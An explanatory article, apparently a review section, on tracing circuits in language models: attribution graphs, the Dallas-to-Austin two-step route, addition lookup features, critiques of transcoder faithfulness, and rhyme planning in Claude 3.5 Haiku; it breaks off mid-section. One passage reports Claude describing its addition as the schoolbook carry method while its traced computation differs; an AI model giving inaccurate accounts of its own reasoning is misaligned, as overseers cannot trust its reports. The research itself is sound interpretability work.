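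Pruning keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose these cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary. On one prompt, the usual 80% cut-off for nodes left 55 of them, while a 95% cut-off would have left 236.

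What remains is still hard to follow, so Ameisen and colleagues merge features that play the same role into groups called supernodes. When their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the three "Digital" features described earlier matter only because they indicate a word starting with D, so they go into one group. On another prompt, these features might belong in different groups. The researchers tried several automatic clustering methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

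The graph describes a substitute model built from transcoder features, so the last step is to test the graph by intervening in the original model. The researchers multiply a group's activity by some factor, hold the MLP outputs at the changed values over a range of layers, and let the later layers run. Setting features to zero tends to change the output too little, so the factor is often −1 or lower. The researchers suspect that zeroing has too little effect because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

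Some results of such an experiment are close to guaranteed. Suppose the graph has feature A raising B, B raising C, and C raising the output. With attention held fixed, suppressing A lowers B almost by construction, because the graph's edge from A to B comes from the same fixed weights. The experiment therefore tests the graph mainly through the effects on C and the output. Lindsey and colleagues also settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

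### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it could have memorised that texts mentioning Dallas and a capital tend to mention Austin afterwards.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a path through Texas and a shortcut around it in the graph. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together make "Austin" a more likely output, both directly and by activating "say Austin" features. The shortcut is an edge from Dallas straight to "say Austin".

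Inhibiting the groups one at a time mostly had the effects expected from this graph. Inhibiting the Dallas features made the Texas and "say Austin" features less active, hardly changed "say a capital", and led the model to name other states' capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on the Texas features. When "say a capital" was inhibited, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

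Inhibiting a group of features shows that the group matters, but breaking any important part of a model will change its answer. Swapping one group for another is a harder test because it has one correct result. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some required switching on the new features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

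So the second step takes whichever state is represented and finds its capital. The swap shows that the shortcut is too weak to keep "Austin" as the top answer once California has replaced Texas, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes.

### The same question in other models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found the same two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, by tracing a similar question through the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. From the 257 neurons in the trace, the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups: Dallas, state, capital, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers knew which groups to look for, so the interventions are better evidence than this match. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer,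 and suppressing the Texas neurons made it name other states' capitals. Turning down a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

Grouping features by hand can take a researcher one to two hours per graph, and later work has automated it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features and asked it to sort them. They tested this on Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, using 50 questions about US states and 50 about countries. GPT-5 mini found a group for the state or country in 97 of the 100 questions. Suppressing that group made Gemma less likely to give the right answer, and doubling it made the right answer more likely, even on questions Gemma had originally got wrong.

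But a group with a sensible label doesn't necessarily do anything. *ADAG* (2026), which also groups components automatically, found that many groups labeled as other states and their capitals in Llama's Dallas circuit hardly affected the answer. Steering one group related to capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with 93% probability, but steering several others left the probability of "Austin" above 94%.

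Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the Texas step in Gemma-3-4B-it, another small Google model, using directions in the residual stream instead of features. They calculated a direction for each word from how changes at a given layer affect the output on average. At the token for the city, they replaced the direction for its state with the direction for another state. In 40 pairs of US questions, the model gave the new state's capital 92% of the time. Swapping the direction for the city, such as Dallas for Oakland, worked only 65% of the time. By the middle layers, the state stored at "Dallas" seems to determine the answer more than the city's name does.

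The model also has a copy of the state at the last token, "is", but it apparently works out the capital from the copy at the city's token. "Texas" becomes readable at "is" a few layers before "Austin" does, as if the two steps happened there in order, yet swapping the state there produced the new capital at most 8% of the time. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model answer "California", so the later copy can still affect what the model says next.

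The evidence from questions about cities outside the US was mixed. In 77% of them, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country, as one might expect if the model had memorised the link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's token changed the answer to the new country's capital 98% of the time. A memorised route may exist for these cities too, but the country still controls the answer. All these percentages come from questions the model could already answer, 25 of 46 for the US and 30 of 51 for the rest of the world. Most of its wrong answers gave the intermediate step, such as "Florida" for Tampa, or repeated the city.

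### Two routes to 95

Researchers can analyze addition much more exactly, because they can test a feature on every input in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity at the "=" in all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted the results on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature that responds to the sum appears as diagonal stripes, and one that responds to the last digits of the two numbers appears as regularly spaced dots.

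Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately. On the rough-size path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates "the sum is near 92". On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum ends in 5". A third path works at medium precision.

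Neither result is enough alone, because several numbers are near 92 and one in every ten numbers ends in 5. But 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5, since the next closest, 85, is 7 away. Both routes increase the activation of a feature for sums ending in 95, and together they make "95" the most likely output. In general, the last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 are enough to determine the answer.

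When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method people learn at school rather than this one. It said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They think the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

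### Why the model needs a lookup step

The features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" are called lookup features because they work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show that the model cannot go from the two numbers to a feature for their sum in one step.

A feature's input is a sum of contributions. If the two numbers are $x$ and $y$, each contributes separately:

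$$h(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + c$$

Let the constant $c$ include the feature's threshold, so that the feature is active whenever $h$ is above zero. Now suppose there were a feature for "the sum is 5". It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) + 2c = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left are above zero, their total is too, so at least one term on the right must also be above zero. That means the feature is also active for 1 + 3, which is 4, or for 2 + 4, which is 6, so it isn't a feature for 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

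The constraint allows a feature for "the sum is more than 90", with $f(x) = x$, $g(y) = y$ and $c = -90$. It rules out a feature that is active near a particular sum but inactive for lower and higher sums. A feature for "the sum is near 92" is therefore impossible, because a feature active for 32 + 60 and 60 + 32 would also have to be active for 32 + 32 or 60 + 60. The rough route needs lookup features as well for this reason.

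A lookup feature solves this problem by responding to a combination of inputs. Suppose $f$ is 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, $g$ is 1 if the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is −1.5. Then $h$ is 0.5 if both conditions hold and negative if only one does. A feature in a later layer can detect "the sum ends in 5" by adding up the lookup features for 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, in either order. Part of this pattern appears directly in the fixed weights between Claude's features, where "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features both feed into features for saying a number that ends in 5.

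### Breaking one route at a time

If the two routes are separate, damaging one should leave the other working. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting each group of features in turn to the negative of its normal activity. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the whole last-digit route, including the lookup feature and "the sum ends in 5", but "the sum is near 92" mostly survived. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse.

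With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98; with "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91. Both wrong answers are in the nineties, which supports the claim that the circuit handles size and last digit separately. But the graph doesn't explain which wrong digit the model will give. If the circuit added the remaining digit to itself, 9 + 9 would explain the 8 in 98, but 6 + 6 would lead to 92, not 91. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the 98.

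Suppressing the later features had more diffuse effects. Suppressing the "6 + 9" lookup features spread the model's probability over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread it over a wider range.

There is good evidence for last-digit components in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* ran the same 10,000 sums through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured how much each neuron contributed to each answer. For every last digit from 0 to 9, at least one neuron's contribution separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUROC of 0.9 or better, counting neurons that push against the digit as well as for it. To check that this kind of search doesn't find neurons for just any pattern, the researchers also looked for neurons tied to remainders after division by 2 to 9. They found almost none, except for division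 by 2 and by 5, where the last digit determines the remainder. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may instead track the approximate size of the sum.

Addition also shows how easily people mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a "6 + 9" lookup feature as "sum ends in 5", because they had relied on example texts in which a 5 often came next. They found the mistake using the grid of 10,000 sums. Patel and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5 mini's labels for arithmetic, which were too coarse to capture the known structure. No such grid exists for features like "Texas" or "say a capital", so similar mistakes in the Dallas circuit would be much harder to notice.

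### One lookup feature, many tasks

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 + 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no sums. One is a table of start and end times for astronomical measurements. Each measurement period lasts 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature is active just before the end time of a period that runs from minute 6 to minute 45. Another is a table of costs that rise steadily from month to month.

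In the oddest case, the prompt is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* that stops just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. For volume 36 that is 1995, and the last digit again comes from 6 + 9. The graph for this prompt contains five features that also appear in the plain addition problems, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

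An intervention confirmed that the feature does the same job here. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" lookup features with "9 + 9" ones, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is stronger evidence than the 98 in the earlier experiment because the researchers inserted a specific replacement and got the digit it implies. They still don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or which numbers to add.

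*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) reports similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a 12-month cycle. The same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, compute the sum for months and for the other cyclic concepts tested. These neurons form separate clusters for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, but none for patterns that repeat every 12.

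That description of addition as repeating patterns differs from the lookup tables in Claude, though the two partly overlap, since a feature for a last digit repeats every 10 numbers. Ameisen and colleagues think some of their less important features may be by-products of such patterns, but point out that others, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't repeat in this way. We don't yet know whether repeating patterns or lookup tables describe the computation better, and the answer may differ between models.

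The model also reuses smaller parts of the Dallas circuit. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with one place swapped for another, such as Dallas for Oakland, and found that 64% of early-layer features carried over, while the late "say X" features were more specialised.

A circuit used for many tasks also has to avoid outputting its result at the wrong time. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, so it must compute 9 without outputting it. In the graph, the "4 + 5" features do promote the output "9". But features that respond to the type of expression indicate that a multiplication is still to come. When these are active, the "4 + 5" features also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result and lead to 27.

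## How far can a traced circuit be trusted?

An attribution graph describes a substitute model, so how much it reveals about the original model depends on how closely the two agree. They agree closely enough for a graph to suggest mechanisms worth testing, but the graph shouldn't be accepted without those tests.

### How close the substitute comes

The simplest check is to run the substitute by itself. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in their 18-layer model with the output of a 10-million-feature transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They sampled the prompts from public text and kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the score. The choice of prompts probably matters a lot. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave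 the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time, though the two studies also used different models and transcoders.

On average, the 18-layer model's transcoder fails to reproduce about 11.5% of the MLP output. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder fails to reproduce 21.7%, even though it has 30 million features and uses about 235 of them per token, compared with 88 for the 18-layer model. Each layer therefore works from slightly wrong inputs, and the errors accumulate.

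The graph for one prompt includes error terms that make the substitute's output match the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. These terms appear as error nodes, which have no inputs. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the answer, "telephone", came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes. Sometimes error nodes hide the steps of interest. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

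A better test is to change something in both models and see whether the effects match. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. This is a good result, but direct effects agree almost automatically, for the reason given earlier, and the comparison used only the sizes of the effects, not their signs.

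Another test compared the whole internal state of the two models after a disturbance. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles), or an angle of about 37 degrees. In the more detailed results, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8. Agreement fell with every further layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions.

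These figures look worse than the successful experiments on Dallas and addition would suggest, partly because those experiments are a less demanding test. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, choose the layer where the change has the largest effect, and check whether other groups become more or less active. A graph also predicts how any one feature affects any other, and researchers have tested far fewer of those predictions.

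The Dallas and addition circuits also come from the roughly one quarter of prompts where tracing succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in those cases, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Right output, wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could mislead, because different calculations can produce the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case simple enough to see this happen. The "model" takes a list of numbers and replaces each with its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons per number:

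$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

No number in the list affects any other. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons as its features. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detected this list and produced all three 1s at once. It had memorised the list, whereas the original model has no such feature and processes this list like any other.

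To see what goes wrong, ignore the zeros and suppose the extra feature adds up the three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three outputs if it is positive:

| Input | Original model's output | Extra feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The two agree perfectly on the repeated list. But a graph based on this feature would show the first number contributing to the second and third outputs, which it never does in the original. Lowering the first number exposes the mistake.

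The penalty that keeps features sparse causes memorised features to appear, because a faithful account of the repeated list needs three active features and a memorised one needs only one. In Olah's tests, memorised features appeared when the combination of repetition and sparsity penalty was strong enough.

One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original model, changing the first number changes only the first output, but in the transcoder the extra feature makes all three outputs change, so the Jacobians differ even on the repeated list. Adding a penalty for this difference to the training objective removed the memorised feature, though it left some other features slightly distorted.

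Olah describes the work as very preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder might match the Jacobian only superficially, through features that respond steeply but are rarely active. And in a model with superposition, part of the true Jacobian is interference that the transcoder should not copy.

An ordinary transcoder must also match the model's result after every layer, which leaves little room for its computation to differ from the model's.

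### Skipped steps

A feature in an early layer of a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to the outputs of later layers, which makes it easier for the transcoder to skip steps in the model's computation. The February 2026 post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training rewards this skipping.

Its main evidence is a hand-built network that computes "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true". Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. Four neurons in the first layer compare the members of each pair:

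$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

A neuron in the second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$ from the first layer's outputs. If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1, and so is $i$. If only one pair differs, $e+f+g+h$ is 1 and $i$ is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table from the inputs to both layers' outputs. A circuit traced through this transcoder would show the inputs producing the final answer directly, with the comparisons as a by-product. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one learned to use the comparisons.

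The shortcut reduces the sparsity penalty because an active feature adds little to it by writing to extra layers. The penalty depends on the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors, which grows only with the square root of their number when they are equally long. If each vector has length 1, a feature that writes to four layers has a combined length of 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer have a total of 4.

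Real models show some signs of the same bias. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. When graphs for Gemma-2-2B used a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers, but it built up steadily across layers with per-layer transcoders.

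The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations. Gemma has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and turning them down changed "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence, so their effect is not limited to memorised text. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, so that graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

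One reader of the post pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function correctly, and asked whether it matters which circuit the transcoder shows if the answers are right. The reply was that a transcoder is supposed to reveal how the original model got the answer. Another reader would worry only if the shortcut led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, which the post hadn't tested. A lookup table is also much easier to learn for 16 inputs than for all of language. In the licence example, the post concedes that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the per-layer transcoder could be the one showing structure that the model doesn't have. The conference abstract calls the evidence from real models preliminary.

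Ameisen and colleagues had already found an example of the problem. When they gave their model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph left this out. The two kinds of transcoder were about equally faithful in their tests of how the substitute responds to disturbances, however, so it is doubtful that switching to per-layer transcoders would solve the problem. The remedy the post presents as most promising, penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, is also uncertain. One reader tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

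If the argument is right, cross-layer graphs will tend to omit real steps rather than invent them. This gives little reason to doubt the Texas step in the Dallas circuit, which the graph includes and the swap to California confirmed. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" is more doubtful, because the graph would show the same edge if it omitted a step between them.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

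A circuit that is correct for one prompt could still be useless as a description of how the model does the task if the model uses different parts for other prompts, or if the same parts matter for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both possibilities in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

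They scored the importance of every unit on 1,000 examples per task, and counted the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the units that appear in at least half of the $N$ example circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

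Median reuse was 88.6% with the EAP-IG scoring method and 78.4% with the RelP scoring method when the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively, when they were single neurons.

Reused parts may still be unimportant, so Li and Subramani also measured necessity. They switched off the task's circuit, and separately a random set of other units of the same size and type:

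$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

If normal accuracy is 80%, and it falls to 70% when the random set is removed and to 30% when the circuit is removed, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. Most circuits made of heads and MLP layers had clearly positive necessity. The exception was the logic task, where the model reused the same parts, but removing them hurt accuracy little more than removing random ones.

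Circuits made of larger units failed the specificity test. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit for circuits found with EAP-IG, and 5.4 points more for those found with RelP. This is probably because these circuits consist largely of MLP layers that the model needs for almost everything. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up more than 93% of the circuits found with EAP-IG. Neuron circuits were far more specific, as removing a task's own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's.

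Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and MLP layers depended more on the scoring method than on the task. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 0.56 for two different tasks scored with EAP-IG, but only 0.23 for the same task scored with two different methods. Such a circuit therefore partly reflects the scoring method, and not just how the model divides up its work.

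The study includes preliminary evidence that circuits made of features have similar problems, though it didn't focus on transcoder features. Some better evidence supports the cases in the previous section. The Oakland prompt's circuit matched the Dallas one, and the "6 + 9" feature served the same function in a journal citation as in a sum. But these are selected examples, and a graph for one prompt doesn't show how often its circuit recurs.

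### Tracing the model's own neurons

One way to avoid the errors of a substitute is to trace the original neurons. This used to seem hopeless because neuron circuits came out far larger than feature circuits. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research lab Transluce, this was largely because researchers had measured the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons' activity before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching to RelP for scoring closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features.

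The test was subject–verb agreement, on four sets of template sentences. As before, $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. Let $m(C)$ be its value when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activity, $m(M)$ its value in the intact model, and $m(\emptyset)$ its value when all neurons are set to their averages. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

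If the intact model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone 3.8 and the fully ablated model 0, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but with only the circuit ablated, and should be close to 0. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values of both.

Tracing neurons takes no extra training and leaves no error nodes. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100 data-centre chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours.

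Two other problems are that RelP treats attention as fixed when it assigns scores and that many neurons still have several meanings. Li and Subramani also found that only about 4% of an example's neurons belonged to the circuit for its task. This suggests that a small circuit that works on template sentences may not describe how the model handles more varied text.

This kind of faithfulness is also weaker than the kind Olah is concerned with. It measures whether the circuit gives the right output, and the memorised feature also gave the right output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that there is no unified way to measure whether a circuit follows the same algorithm as the model. Completeness comes closest, but the full measure requires more than the single ablation above and takes too much computation.

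### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers changed the model instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing which quotation mark closes a string. To find each one, they froze as many nodes as possible at their average activity while keeping performance above a set level. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

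The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit led to a prediction that the researchers could check. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and it treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is better evidence for a mechanism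 than reproducing the answers used to find it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and each circuit that the researchers studied in detail took about a day of work. They haven't managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the approach to produce frontier models. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark, but a second test had a weaker effect.

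Even in a sparse model, a small, readable circuit can misrepresent what the model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduced the smaller circuits on two language tasks, with a weaker result on a third, and then tested the method used to find circuits. In a pronoun test, it searched for a circuit that writes "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model doesn't do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, writing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

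Another experiment searched for a circuit that picks the pronoun matching the first of two names in a sentence. In every sentence used for the search, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that did well on such sentences. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, because they followed this second rule, which the full model wasn't using. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on the same-gender sentences.

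These experiments set unused nodes to zero, which may give less faithful circuits than setting them to averages, as OpenAI did. The results are also evidence against the search method rather than sparse training. The search keeps whichever nodes give the right output, so it can build a circuit from parts that do something else in the full model. According to the post, attribution graphs should be less prone to this because their pruning doesn't directly optimise the output, but this still needs testing.

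## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku choose a rhyme before writing the line?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," as the first line. Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. A model could improvise, starting the line without regard to the rhyme and looking for a suitable word only at the end, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it.

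The researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, which seems the more natural guess for a system trained to predict one token at a time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, they set out to show that the model didn't plan. They thought they would find one path that made the last word fit the meaning and another that made it rhyme, with the two meeting at the end of the line.

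### What counts as planning

A model's internal activity often contains information about words it hasn't written yet, but that doesn't by itself mean the model is planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, though continuing the sequence takes no planning.

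Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and has an internal representation of some word $t$. The model plans forward if that representation causes it to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$, so that $t$ is not the next token. It plans backward if the representation also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for $t$. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

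Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already have a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas", and ablating it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. That would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the representation would also have to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict after "The capital of Texas" without knowing the capital.

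A couplet leaves much more room for the ending a model has chosen to influence the words before it, because words that lead well to one ending may not suit another. For example, "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit".

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues traced an attribution graph back from the word "rabbit" to find out where it came from. An important part of the circuit is at the newline token between the two lines, seven words before the rhyme. Features active on "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at "starving", the last token before the rhyme. The full graph also contains features for other parts of the sound, such as the "ab" in "grab".

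The "rabbit" features at the newline seem to be the ordinary ones for that word, not special features for planned words. A "green" feature that the researchers took from another poem also seems to be ordinary, since it responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings. These features look like a possible plan because of where they are active. The model also stores other information at newlines. When a request is harmful, for instance, features for "harmful request" are often active on the newlines between the user's message and the reply.

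### Changing the ending

The researchers tested the graph by changing features at the newline. In one set of tests, they kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and looked at how it ended. In the other, they let the model rewrite the whole line and used 500 samples per test to estimate how often each last word came up.

| Change at the newline | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when the model rewrites the line |
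|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
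| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The evidence for forward planning is in the middle column. Suppressing "rabbit" left the "habit" features at 98% of their normal activity, and the model switched to "habit". Suppressing the rhyme features cut the activity of both candidates to less than a tenth of normal, as the graph predicts. The model then ended the line with animals that suit "starving" but don't rhyme with "grab it". With an "ee" rhyme injected, it chose animals whose names end in that sound.

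These interventions suppressed a group by setting it to between −10 and −15 times its normal activity, compared with −2 times in the Dallas experiments. Such strong steering can have artificial effects, so it matters whether the same kind of change also works elsewhere in the text.

### Steering at every other position

Lindsey and colleagues tried the intervention at each token separately, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green", and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". Only steering at the newline had an effect. If the injected feature simply made "green" more likely wherever it was added, steering near the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

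In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) separates this result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim would also be true of an improvising model if steering could change the rhyme only at the token just before it, when the model chooses the word. The case for planning therefore depends on the other two claims.

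In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence supports all three, but the position test covers only one poem. Jacopin also criticises the paper for not documenting the steering strength. This criticism is fair for the position test, though the paper does give multipliers for the interventions in the table. The omission makes the position test harder to repeat, because a strength that works at one position, or in one model, may be wrong for another.

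### Writing towards the rhyme

The results so far show that the newline features affect the last word. Backward planning requires them to also affect the words before it, so Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph, starting from the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it. They promoted features that are active before comparisons ending in a noun, in text such as "like a", and those features raised the probability of "like".

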